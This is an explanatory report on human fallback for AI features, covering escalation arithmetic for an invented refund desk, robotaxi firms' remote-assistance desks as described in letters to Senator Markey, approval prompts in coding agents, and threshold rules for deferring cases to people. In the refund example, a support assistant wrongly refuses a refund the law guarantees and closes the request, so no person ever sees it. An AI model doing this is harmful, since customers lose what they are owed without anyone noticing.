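# Human fallback for AI features that are not yet reliable under load

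## What a human fallback is and why unfinished features ship with one

A human fallback is a planned way for a person to answer, approve, take over or redo a case that an automated feature cannot handle reliably. Banks, online shops, robotaxi companies and makers of coding tools all use some form of it. It lets a firm release an AI feature that cannot yet handle every case, expecting staff (or sometimes the user) to deal with the rest. Whether that works depends partly on the software and partly on how many people are free when the cases arrive.

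### A refund desk

In an invented example, an online shop's support assistant receives 1,000 refund requests an hour, settles 950 and passes 50 to staff. Passing a case from the system to a person is an *escalation*, and the *escalation rate*, the share of all cases escalated, is 5%. Staff spend an average of six minutes on each escalated case, which is the *handling time*. Fifty cases an hour at a tenth of an hour each give an *offered load* of 5, meaning that escalated refunds keep five people busy on average. The shop has eight people on duty, so their *utilisation*, the offered load divided by the number on duty, is about 63%. Requests arrive at uneven intervals, and the spare capacity keeps waits short.

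Some cases that belong with the eight never reach them. Suppose the assistant refuses a refund that the law guarantees and closes the request. This is a *missed escalation*, in which the system mishandles a case that should have gone to a person. The case never enters anyone's queue, so the shop learns of it from a complaint or an audit, if at all.

Now a courier company installs a faulty update that marks thousands of parcels as lost. The assistant cannot check the resulting claims, so it escalates 400 cases an hour to staff instead of the usual 50. A sharp rise in escalations with one shared cause is a *surge*. The team of eight can close 80 cases an hour, so after one hour the *backlog* (escalated cases not yet dealt with) is 320. Even if the courier repairs its data then, the team can clear only 30 backlogged cases an hour on top of the usual 50, so catching up takes more than ten hours.

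The shop can prepare for such an hour by choosing a *safe state*, which is what the system does to limit harm if no person answers. The assistant might keep the request open, suspend the deadline for returns and tell the customer when to expect a reply. The standard term for automated vehicles is "minimal risk condition". The shop can also practise *load shedding*, which means refusing or postponing some work so that staff can finish the rest in time. For example, it can leave questions about loyalty points until the evening.

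Robotaxi companies run a comparable desk for *remote assistance*, in which a person elsewhere advises an automated vehicle while it continues to drive itself. Before opening the assistant to a second country, the shop might set a *stage gate*, a condition fixed in advance that a feature must meet before it reaches more users, places or tasks. For example, staff might have to answer 95% of escalated cases within ten minutes over four weeks. If a board or regulator asks why anyone should trust the system, the shop needs a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

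### Four jobs for the person

People in the field usually call all of this "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where a person must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's responses become training material. The person behind a support assistant may have any of four jobs, which differ in how long they take and how much has already gone wrong when the person starts.

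The lightest form of human fallback is confirming an action that the system proposes. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a software company's support desk where a senior reviewer must approve refunds above a set sum, and two reviewers vote on refunds above a higher one. A confirmation may take seconds, but the refund waits until a reviewer gives it. Developers also build AI agents that ask their own users for approval, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that this blurs the line between user and overseer.

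Sometimes the system needs a person to make one judgement and can do the rest itself. At the same support desk, the drafting agent can stop halfway and ask the handler whether the customer should get a refund or a replacement. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of AI agents in professional software, includes a tool that lets the agent say what help it needs and why. A human expert then performs that step, and the agent continues from the result.

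Taking over demands more of the person, who becomes responsible for the case. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. A worker there supervises each of the AI system's chats. When the worker or a monitoring algorithm escalates a chat, the worker takes it over and completes it.

Anyone who takes over must first find out what has happened. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for the original request word for word, a summary of what the agent tried, the reason for the escalation, the saved state of the work and a next step that is clearly only a suggestion. Commercial products supply much of this. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history and relevant variables, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written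 summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. It found no check in any of the three products that the person receiving the material had understood it. The time spent reading this material is part of the handling time.

The last job of a human fallback is to redo work after the system has finished. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes an expert who does the task in place of the AI from one who reviews the AI's output and corrects it where necessary, typically because the system's confidence score was low. If the review happens before the customer sees the output, little harm is done. Otherwise, the work is often redone only when the customer comes back. At Taobao, Wang and colleagues found that 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. Chats suitable for the AI were less than a tenth of the total, so most of those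 repeat contacts followed chats handled by people.

A firm chooses which of these jobs a person can do when it designs the feature. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, attributes what people could see, stop or undo to how a firm had deployed the agent, not to the underlying model. Users needed controls between full delegation and switching the agent off, but few interfaces offered them. A firm that gives people no way to confirm the AI's work or take it over will end up having them redo it.

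### Model switches and total outages

Microsoft's toolkit for designers treats human fallback as one form of a wider design pattern, which it calls falling back to other strategies. The pattern belongs to a guideline on narrowing or gracefully degrading a service when the system is uncertain, and it covers the extreme case where the system is too uncertain to act at all. Designers first work with a machine-learning practitioner to find the threshold beyond which failure becomes more likely or more harmful to the user. At that threshold, the system hands the case to another automated method, such as an older technology or a simpler model, or to a person, either the user or a member of support staff.

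These branches behave very differently under load. Switching to another model needs computing capacity but no staff, and the user may never notice it. This report does not count that switch as a human fallback, though a firm can try a second model first and send a person only the cases that neither model can handle.

Manual working during a total outage is different again, because the software no longer selects the hard cases. In the shop, staff would have to handle all 1,000 requests an hour. At six minutes each, that would take 100 people instead of five, or perhaps 60, since many of the requests would be easy. A desk of eight is a fallback for the 5%, and the shop needs another plan for when the assistant goes down.

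Microsoft also lists the ways a fallback can fail. It may come too late to help, the signal that control is passing to a person may be unclear, or the user may not know how to take over or what to do afterward. Microsoft recommends telling users about the hand-off early enough for them to agree or react.

### Why firms release early, and what it costs

Real cases reveal faults that the developers did not think to test for. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the digital bank Nubank, built an assistant for customers waiting for a card. The baseline version could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could look up deliveries, detect frustration and escalate early, and finally reissue a card without staff. The share of customers whose problem was solved without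 a person rose by 29 percentage points.

That is the company's own account, and it complicates the argument a little, because offline tests prompted each of those changes and their scores closely tracked customer satisfaction. But Nubank had built the test sets from real support conversations, and Gupta and colleagues still found that live use could reveal what the tests might miss, such as a rising escalation rate on a newly launched product. So a firm needs real cases for both offline testing and live monitoring, and a fallback is one way to collect them while a person helps the customer.

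How well a human fallback serves customers is less certain. The Taobao system could not reliably complete even the standard chats that Alibaba had chosen for it, so a worker supervised every one. In a randomised experiment in August 2024, with 647 workers and 680,676 chats, Wang and colleagues found that the AI shortened chats and barely changed the rate of repeat contacts, but customers' ratings of the chats eligible for the AI fell substantially. The supervising workers prevented only some of the harm. Alibaba extended the system to all workers the day after the experiment ended.

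Firms rush partly for money, because an assistant held back until it can handle every case earns and saves nothing in the meantime. Klarna, a payments company, launched its assistant in 2024. In the first month it handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, according to CX Today, which drew on company accounts. On those figures, the assistant did not handle more than a million other chats that month.

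A human fallback makes customers wait and requires the firm to provide staff. From 1 January 2027, California will require a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue to make a good-faith effort to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes of their asking, or else fix an appointment within one business day, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). An earlier draft, which CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) preserves, allowed five minutes. National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* advises companies to check whether their staffing can support the new waiting times.

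A less visible problem is that users who do not know a person is involved may type things they would not tell a stranger. The California law forbids large businesses from presenting their chatbots as human, but does not require them to disclose that a worker is watching a chatbot's conversation. Customers do seem to want a person available. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026), 87% said the option to reach a human was essential when a company uses generative AI for support, though half also said such AI made their interactions easier.

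### The arithmetic of growth

Suppose the shop's assistant improves a great deal, and the escalation rate falls from 5% to 2%. Over the same period use grows tenfold. The number of cases that reach people changes by the growth in use multiplied by the ratio of the two rates:

10 × (2% ÷ 5%) = 4

People receive four times as many cases, even though the software has improved a lot on the measure its developers probably track. To keep the human workload level, the rate would also have had to fall tenfold, to 0.5%.

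| | Before | After | After, with harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Escalation rate | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Escalated cases per hour | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Handling time | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Offered load | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Utilisation with eight people | 63% | 250% | 375% |

At 250% utilisation, the eight people close 80 cases an hour while 200 arrive, so the backlog grows by 120 every hour. The last column is a guess, but a reasonable one, because an assistant tends to learn the routine cases first and leave people with the difficult ones, which take longer. If the average handling time rises by half, a fourfold increase in cases becomes a sixfold increase in work.

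Small percentages turn into large numbers of people at the scale of the biggest services. Taobao handles up to a million chats on its busiest days, and the average chat in the experiment by Wang and colleagues lasted 462 seconds. If 1% of a million chats went to staff at that length, they would add up to nearly 1,300 hours of conversation in a day. (Workers there juggle several chats at once, so the paid hours would be fewer.)

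A falling escalation rate may also mean either that the assistant has learned to solve more cases or that the firm has let it keep more of them. In the shop at its new size, a drop from 5% to 2% leaves the assistant with 300 more cases an hour. If it gets one in ten of these wrong, 30 more customers an hour receive a wrong answer that no member of staff sees. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) argues that a high hand-off rate need not mean failure, since a timely hand-off can show that a system recognises its limits. Pricing, however, can discourage hand-offs. Zendesk, which sells support software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). That is fair to the client, but it means the vendor earns more when fewer cases reach a person.

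### What "reliable under load" requires

The phrase contains two requirements, and a firm can meet either without the other.

At its busiest hour, the software must still answer in time, get the same share of cases right as in a quiet hour, and identify the cases it cannot handle and send them on with their history. Technical faults matter as much as bad answers. The self-service rate of a Nubank assistant that explains the bank's products fell by 1.5 points because some requests to the language model failed, according to Gupta and colleagues. In the enlarged shop, a drop of that size would add 150 cases an hour to the staff's 200.

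There must be enough people at that same hour to answer within the time a case allows, and they need the information and authority to settle it. Speed is easier to regulate than authority. While California's bill was under debate, a coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, asked legislators to clarify whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute rule or only one who could resolve the issue. The final text in GovBuddy defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides direct service or support, and does not mention authority to resolve issues. On a plain reading, a business could meet the 15-minute deadline with someone who cannot resolve the issue, although the law also calls for a good-faith effort to keep total waiting under an hour.

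A firm learns almost nothing about one requirement by testing the other. The shop could run 10,000 simulated requests an hour through its assistant, confirm that it escalates the right 2%, and still have only eight people to handle 200 cases an hour. Hiring twenty more would fix that but wouldn't help the customer whose refund the assistant wrongly refused, because that case never reaches the desk.

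## How companies run human fallbacks today

Robotaxi and driverless-truck companies have described their human fallbacks in more detail than most firms, largely because Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven of them 14 questions on 3 February 2026 about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox also sent letters. The companies are describing themselves to a critic, and much of the text is reassurance, but most of the letters explain who starts an escalation, what the remote assistant can do and how the vehicle behaves if the connection fails.

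### One request at Waymo

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a public explanation of the service, gives the example of a robotaxi that approaches road works and cannot tell which lane an odd pattern of cones closes. The car's software sends a question to remote assistance. Agents there respond to requests and do not continuously monitor vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The software also sends requests when it could proceed confidently but more context might help.

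The system matches the request with an available agent certified for that type of question. Some questions are trivial, such as whether the car is empty or clean, while others involve finding a way around an obstacle. The agent sees live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car's sensors have detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. For the cones, the agent may only need to say which lane is closed. The agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

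The driving software makes the final decision. It checks the agent's suggestion against current sensor data and can delay or reject it. In a video that Waymo cites in its letter to Markey, the car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car reverses to make space, and the agent proposes that it rejoin the road. Waymo says in the letter that the average time between request and answer is "a matter of seconds", including the time the agent needs to look and respond. The agent then returns to a pool and takes the next request from any car.

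Waymo says that for the vast majority of requests, the car moves on before the agent replies. The car keeps using its own sensors while it waits, and once the scene changes it no longer needs an answer. An agent may still have spent a few seconds looking at the request, so to plan staffing, a company needs to know both how many requests cars send and how many answers they use. If neither the software nor the agent can get a car moving, roadside staff retrieve it.

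Traffic lights without power are an exception. The software treats the junction as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from an agent that it is safe to go. The car then waits for the answer, as Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission after a blackout in San Francisco had slowed those answers. Waymo's phrase "advice, not control" is accurate about steering and braking, but at a dark signal the agent's confirmation can decide when the car moves off.

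### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote-assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. They worked from four centres, one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in different cities in the Philippines. Roughly half of the agents were in the United States. If one centre fails, the system reassigns its work to another.

That comes to one agent for every 43 cars, though agents are not each assigned 43 cars. The Axios article *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* described the 70 as overseeing the robotaxis, which suggests monitoring that Waymo says its agents do not do. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* took 70 for the entire workforce. But keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or nearly 300 people at 40 hours each,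 before holidays and sickness. Jalopnik also put the fleet at more than 3,800 by September 2026. Waymo's figure of 70 dates from February, so it does not show whether the number of agents on duty grew with the fleet.

The same 11,760 hours set a rough ceiling on how much help each ride receives. Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week, so agents had at most about 106 seconds of duty time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. If an average session took ten seconds (an invented figure), agents could have handled ten sessions on every ride, or one session in every twenty rides while sitting mostly idle. The staffing figures therefore don't show how often the cars need help.

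Waymo counts requests by city and time of day, and combines the counts with forecasts of trips and mileage to decide how many agents to schedule. The company wrote in its letter that requests per mile have fallen materially, so requests grow more slowly than miles. As in the refund desk example, the amount of work for people can still increase every month.

According to the letter, Waymo measures agents' correctness and handling time, retrains everyone every six months, and withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake until the agent completes remedial training. A tired agent can log out, and the system passes the work to someone else. This protects the agent and the riders but leaves fewer agents available, so the schedule has to allow for that.

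Waymo sends serious events to its Event Response Team, a separate group of its most experienced agents that works only in the United States. Its members respond to collisions, talk to police and riders, collect data for reports to regulators, and arrange towing. These jobs presumably take far longer than a question about cones, so a single average handling time for all agents would obscure how long they take. After a crash, an alert reaches an operator in roughly a tenth of a second so that a person can confirm the collision, but Waymo designs the car to pull over whether or not anyone confirms it.

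The team also has the one Waymo tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles until it is out of traffic. Waymo said in February that nobody had used the tool outside training.

### From advice to direct control

Aurora gives its remote staff the least control over the vehicle. When a truck encounters something like an unusual road closure, it alerts a specialist in Texas or Pennsylvania, who replies with information or advice. Interiano compares the job to dispatching human truck drivers. The truck acts on a suggestion only if its software finds a safe way to do so, and the system is designed so that no one can steer, brake or accelerate the truck remotely.

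At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles for transit agencies and others, the person's role is often to approve the vehicle's decisions. When the vehicle proposes a driving choice outside its pre-approved behaviour, an agent in Ann Arbor, Michigan, approves it or suggests another. The onboard software must then validate the choice, and can adjust, delay or reject it. The system also blocks expired commands, a sensible precaution wherever an answer may arrive after the scene has changed.

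Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, calls its fallback staff "TeleGuidance tacticians". They can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up, as well as see what it is about to do, and they may assess the scene or suggest a path. Zoox writes both that TeleGuidance monitors its fleet and that tacticians are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. Both can be true if someone monitors the fleet as a whole without watching individual cars, but Zoox doesn't explain this in the letter.

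Tesla lets its remote operators do the most. Either the car or a rider can request help, and the operator may advise the car, change its path or destination, move it a short distance forward or back, unlock its doors or reboot its systems. If nothing else has worked, the operator may drive the car directly at up to 10 mph. To take over, the operator needs the software to grant access, a good enough connection, and a car that is almost or completely stationary (one passage of Tesla's letter sets the limit at 2 mph, another requires a standstill). Tesla argues that an operator can move a badly placed car sooner than a field worker, who has to travel to it.

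In the previous section's terms, Aurora's specialists supply one judgement, May Mobility's agents mostly confirm, and Tesla's operators can take over. Giving the remote person more control avoids some trips by field staff, but it requires a better connection and more from the person. If an agent names the wrong lane, the car's software may still catch the mistake, while someone driving the car directly has less of this protection. The software doesn't always catch such mistakes. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

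Working hours vary almost as much as powers:

- Aurora runs round the clock on 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating four days on and three off with three on and four off.
- May Mobility's shifts last 7 hours 45 minutes, of which 6 hours 55 minutes are active work. Agents take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch.
- Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours in the seat, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch, for at most five days in a row.
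- Zoox mentions regular breaks but gives no shift length.

Waymo's example shifts last nine hours and overlap by one, running from 5 am to 2 pm, 1 pm to 10 pm and 9 pm to 6 am, so the desk stays staffed during shift changes. None of the companies reports accuracy or waiting times by hour of the shift, so outsiders can't tell whether Aurora's twelve-hour shifts worsen the answers, or whether its rotation of rest days compensates for the long hours.

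The letters are less complete on what happens when no answer comes. Aurora says that if a specialist fails to respond "for whatever reason", the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo and Zoox say their cars can pull over without a connection. Motional's cars usually stop before requesting help, and remain stopped if nobody can solve the problem remotely. Nuro's come to an unspecified "safe state" if they lose the connection completely. Tesla and May Mobility do not say what their vehicles do.

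Most of the letters deal with lost connections, but a car with a perfect signal may still have to wait because the staff are busy. Zoox is the only one of the seven companies to describe reducing service to match its staff. It tracks how busy the tacticians are across its centres in real time and, if necessary, moves sessions to another centre, calls in more tacticians or makes fewer robotaxis available. Making fewer robotaxis available is load shedding, since it limits new rides before the cars need help.

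### Milliseconds on the network, seconds at the desk

Senator Edward J. Markey asked each company how long a vehicle waits between sending a request and getting a person's attention, but most of the figures he received measure how long a signal takes to cross the network. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by his office, compiles them from the companies' letters and follow-up correspondence. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, Nuro 200, and Motional 300 from the vehicle to the agent and 80 on the way back. The worst cases were 500 milliseconds at May Mobility and 333 at Zoox. Aurora and Tesla supplied neither an average nor a worst case.

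The senator's office sees a safety risk in the gap between Waymo's two figures. It cites research indicating that a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous, and it treats the gap as evidence against Waymo's claim that network distance matters more than physical distance. It also concedes that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote *assistance*.

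If an agent takes several seconds to study a scene and answer, an extra tenth of a second on the line from Manila or Michigan is a small part of the wait. The delay could still matter if the scene changes quickly and the picture is out of date, so the car has to check the answer when it arrives. Delay matters more when a person drives the car remotely, because they have to see an obstacle and brake in time. A car moving at 10 mph covers about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that lets people drive its cars this way, gave Markey no delay figure.

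For an advice desk under load, the important measure is how long a request waits for a free agent. Waymo's "matter of seconds" is the only figure in the seven letters that covers the whole exchange, and it is an average. An average of a few seconds can include very long waits, especially if they all fall in the same hour. Motional measures the time needed to connect and resolve a request when it assesses its agents, but it did not publish the results. None of the seven letters gives a maximum waiting time, so regulators and customers have no stated limit to hold the companies to.

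### The number that all seven withheld

Markey asked how often sessions occur, for example per mile or per trip, and in what proportion of them a person's input changes the vehicle's driving plan. All seven companies declined to say.

Their reasons differed. Aurora wrote that the frequency varies, that it was confident in its procedures, and that operational details in general are proprietary. May Mobility argued that publishing its rate could mislead people, because the rate changes all the time as the technology improves and companies do not measure it in a standard way. Nuro cited security, privacy and trade secrets. Tesla skipped the question and referred to trade secrets at the end of its letter. Motional and Zoox gave no reason.

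Waymo gave the longest answer. It said competitors could use the figures to work out its engineering progress and growth plans. It added that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the software performs, since most requests resolve themselves.

This last point is fair. Ranking companies by their number of requests would favour cars that miss many escalations over cautious ones. In the second part of his question, Markey asked for the share of sessions in which a person changed the car's plan. That figure would largely avoid the problem because it excludes requests that lapsed, but Waymo withheld it too. May Mobility's complaint about inconsistent measurements is also fair, though it seems a better reason to agree on a common definition than to withhold the figures.

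California does have a common definition for a related event. The state's utilities commission counts a "stoppage event" when a driverless car stops for 120 seconds or more and cannot proceed without outside assistance. At a hearing in January 2026, Waymo claimed that its stoppage data was confidential. Three weeks later it released the count for the blackout, but insisted that it had not given up the claim for its routine quarterly reports. It also objected to the measure, arguing that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. People can therefore still dispute what a count means under an agreed definition, but if the count is published, others can at least see the number in dispute.

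Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. This is decent evidence that the software got better at getting around obstacles, or at least that some other kind of request grew much faster. Without totals, the percentages don't measure how much work people do.

Critics take the companies' silence about how often people help the cars as an admission that the help is frequent. Markey's office argues that if people help often, the cars still depend heavily on them, whatever the companies claim about autonomy. In a *Wired* interview relayed by Futurism, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, says companies keep these operations quiet because openness would make clear "how not-capable these systems really are". The silence is some evidence for her view, since a company with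 an impressively low rate would have an obvious reason to advertise it. The evidence isn't strong, because such a company might also stay quiet to avoid having to explain its first bad quarter.

The newsletter Changing Lanes takes the opposite view, that remote assistance is ordinary infrastructure, like the dispatcher a taxi driver radios in a confusing situation, so a car can use human help regularly and still be a success. That seems right, but people outside these companies still need the number to work out the offered load and tell whether 70 people are plenty or barely enough.

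Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate, and says he is working on legislation. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), federal guidance on automated vehicles is getting its first update since 2017, with a new public docket that covers remote assistance. A docket collects comments but does not by itself require companies to publish anything.

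### What riders could have known

On 4 February 2026, the day after Markey sent his letters, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some of the company's agents worked in the Philippines. Press reports treated the use of remote helpers as a revelation, and Markey's office later described them as largely unknown to the public. Changing Lanes replied that Waymo had hidden nothing and that people had not been paying attention.

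Both accounts are partly right. Waymo published its explanation in May 2024, with pictures of the agents' screens, and a curious rider could have learned from it that people helped the cars. But the page compares the service to "phone-a-friend" and gives no staff numbers or locations, so it left customers with little idea of the service's size. Those details appeared on 17 February 2026, two weeks after the senator's letter.

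In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that robotaxis in Austin were driving "with no safety monitor in the car". Electrek, a news site, then reported that Tesla appeared to have people following the robotaxis in another car for the whole trip, according to Futurism. If so, Musk's statement was literally true, but a person was still watching. In its letter of 26 March, Tesla calls the Austin service fully autonomous and does not mention following cars. It does disclose the direct control at up to 10 mph. Tesla's riders had at least as much reason to want to know about that as Waymo's riders had to want to know about Waymo's workers in the Philippines.

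### When the user is the fallback

Coding agents usually rely on their own users as the fallback. Before running a command that could do damage, such as deleting a folder, the agent shows the command and waits for approval. The user can allow it once, allow that kind of command from then on, or refuse. Browser agents may also stop before a purchase, or hand over control at a login page so that the user can type the password. The user or an employer's administrator generally decides in advance which actions need approval.

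Unlike a robotaxi desk, this arrangement scales with the number of users because each new user is also an approver. The vendor has no central queue to run and no night shift to fill. Waiting also does less harm, since a command does not run while the user is at lunch, whereas a car waiting for an answer may be blocking a junction.

The limit is each user's attention. Someone who starts five agents at once has a small queue of prompts to answer, and each one interrupts other work. Allowing a whole class of commands shortens the queue, but those commands then run unchecked. Users who see too many prompts may also stop reading them. Anyone using the tool can approve commands, whereas Waymo's human agents need a certificate for each type of question.

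The table compares the seven vehicle companies with a typical coding agent.

| Deployment | Who starts the escalation | What the person may do | Deadline for an answer | Safe state | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Car's software | Answer questions, suggest a lane or path; the Event Response Team can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | None public; average is "a matter of seconds" | Pulls over if the connection fails; may wait at a dark signal | Agents on duty, centres, typical shifts, network delay |
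| Zoox | Car's software | Assess the scene, suggest a path | None public | Automated pull-over | How it matches service to staff; worst-case network delay |
| Tesla | Car's software or rider | Advise, change the path, reposition the car; drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort | None public | Not stated | Centres, speed limits, shift length |
| Aurora | Truck's software | Give information or advice | None public | Safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway | Centres, shift length |
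| May Mobility | Vehicle's software proposes a choice | Approve it or suggest another | None public | Not stated | Centre, shifts and breaks, network delay |
| Motional | Car's software, usually after stopping | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | None public | Stays stopped; field staff may attend | Centre, share of requests about static obstacles, network delay |
| Nuro | Car's software | Give limited, structured input | None public | Unspecified "safe state" if the connection fails | Network delay |
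| Typical coding agent | Software, under settings chosen in advance | Allow or refuse an action, change the settings | Usually none | The action does not run | The user sees each request |

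## When to hand a case to a person, and how many people that takes

An escalation rule determines which cases go to a person. In its simplest form, the system estimates the chance that its own answer to each case would be wrong, called a risk score, and hands the case over if the score is above a threshold.

Costs should set the threshold. A case belongs with a person when the expected cost of a machine error exceeds the combined cost of the person's time, the person's own errors and the delay. If a wrong outcome costs the same whoever causes it, the condition is

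p × L > S + q × L + D

Here p is the chance that the system is wrong, q the chance that the person is wrong, L the loss from a wrong outcome, S the cost of the person's time and D the cost of the wait. Dividing by L gives the threshold:

p > q + (S + D) ÷ L

Suppose a wrong decision at the refund desk costs the shop $50, six minutes of staff time cost $3, the wait costs $1 in goodwill, and staff get 2% of cases wrong. The threshold is 2% + 4/50, or 10%. It falls to 2.8% if a wrong decision costs $500, and rises to 42% if one costs $10, in which case the assistant should answer nearly all such questions itself. Using one threshold for every kind of case would therefore waste staff time on minor cases and let expensive mistakes through.

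The condition also implies that escalation is worthwhile only when the person is more likely than the system to be right, by enough to justify the staff time and the delay. A firm that has never measured how often its staff are wrong can't set the threshold properly, no matter how good its risk scores are.

### Whether a score of 10% means one error in ten

All of this depends on the scores being *calibrated*, meaning that the system is wrong on about one in ten of the cases it scores at 10%, one in five of those it scores at 20%, and so on. To check, a firm groups past cases by score and compares each group's error rate with its score. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*.

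*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) reports average gaps of 1.1 to 4.8 percentage points between predicted and actual rates for a model that detects bank fraud, depending on the scenario. A gap of 4.8 points would hardly matter if the threshold for handing a case to a person were 50%, but at a threshold of 10%, a group of cases that the system scores at 8% might go wrong 13% of the time, and staff would never see them.

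The scores must be well calibrated, and they must also rank risky cases above safe ones. An assistant that is wrong on 3% of all requests could give every request a score of 3%. It would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could pick out the bad cases. The fraud model ranked cases moderately well. Given one fraudulent and one honest application, it ranked the fraudulent one as riskier 70% to 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

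Scores below the threshold are also harder to check. People see only the cases that the rule sends them, so the firm collects verified answers about risky cases and almost none about the cases it believes to be safe. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, treat this as a central problem for social media platforms, whose reviewers both decide on posts and supply the labels that train the software. They propose sending reviewers some posts mainly for the label, through a separate queue that holds at most one post at a time so that it doesn't take up too much of the reviewers' time. A refund desk could use the cruder method of having staff check a small random sample of the requests that the assistant settled.

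### What a lower threshold buys

In this invented example, a shop receives 1,200 requests an hour, and its assistant would get 38 of them wrong if nobody stepped in. The scores are calibrated, and each escalated case takes six minutes.

| Escalate cases scored above | Cases to staff per hour | Offered load | Missed escalations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 2 | 28 |
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 20 |
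| 5% | 120 | 12 | 15 |
| 2% | 300 | 30 | 9 |

Moving the threshold from 10% to 5% doubles the work and catches five more mistakes an hour, so staff handle twelve extra cases for each mistake caught. Moving it from 5% to 2% takes 30. At the costs above, 10% is about right. The 60 cases scored between 5% and 10% would cost $240 in staff time and waiting, and staff would get about one of them wrong, adding $60 on average. Preventing five mistakes would save $250, so the shop would lose $50 an hour.

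Even at 2%, nine mistakes an hour get through. They are among 900 requests that all look safe, so staff could find them only by reading everything. Lowering the threshold is a poor way to catch mistakes that the system can't recognise as risky, and better scores would help more.

Content platforms often use two thresholds. The software removes a post if its estimated harm is above the upper one, keeps it if below the lower one, and sends it to a reviewer if it falls between. Lykouris and Weng argue that closeness to the borderline is the wrong test for choosing what to review. Suppose one type of post is always trivially rude, so that keeping or removing it makes little difference, while another type is harmless nine times in ten and dangerous the tenth time. The rude posts may sit nearer the borderline, but reviewing the other type does more good because the software's best guess about it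 is sometimes badly wrong. Lykouris and Weng also object that fixed thresholds stay the same however busy the reviewers are, and propose a rule that sends them fewer posts as the queue grows.

### Learning to defer

Escalating cases when the system's uncertainty passes a threshold doesn't account for which cases people are good at. A person may be no better than the software at interpreting a blurred photograph, in which case escalating it gains nothing. In *learning to defer*, developers train the escalation rule on examples that record both the right answer and a person's answer. For each new case, the rule estimates whether the model or the person is more likely to be right and assigns the case accordingly.

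*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the usual way to train a rule for deferring to a person. The model has one output for each possible answer and one more for deferring. Training raises the output for the right answer on every example, and the deferral output only on examples that the person got right. In use, the system defers if the deferral output is at least as high as all the others.

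Developers can train the model and the rule together, or train the rule on top of a finished model. Joint training lets the model specialise in the cases it will keep, because it isn't penalised for mistakes on cases that go to people. Alves and colleagues think joint training is unsuitable for real use, because the model is then worst at the cases it normally passes on and has to answer them when too few people are available. This objection seems strong for any feature whose fallback may run out of staff.

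### Human time at a fixed price

Early versions had no such shortage. Lykouris and Weng trace the approach to C. K. Chow's work of 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that may decline to answer. In the models that followed, the system pays a fixed fee to hand off a case and gets the correct answer immediately. This simplifies the mathematics, because researchers can judge each case separately and add up the losses. But the fee is the same for the ten-thousandth case of the day as for the first, and nobody ever waits. If one expert is better than the software and all of their colleagues, the best policy in such a model is to send that expert every case.

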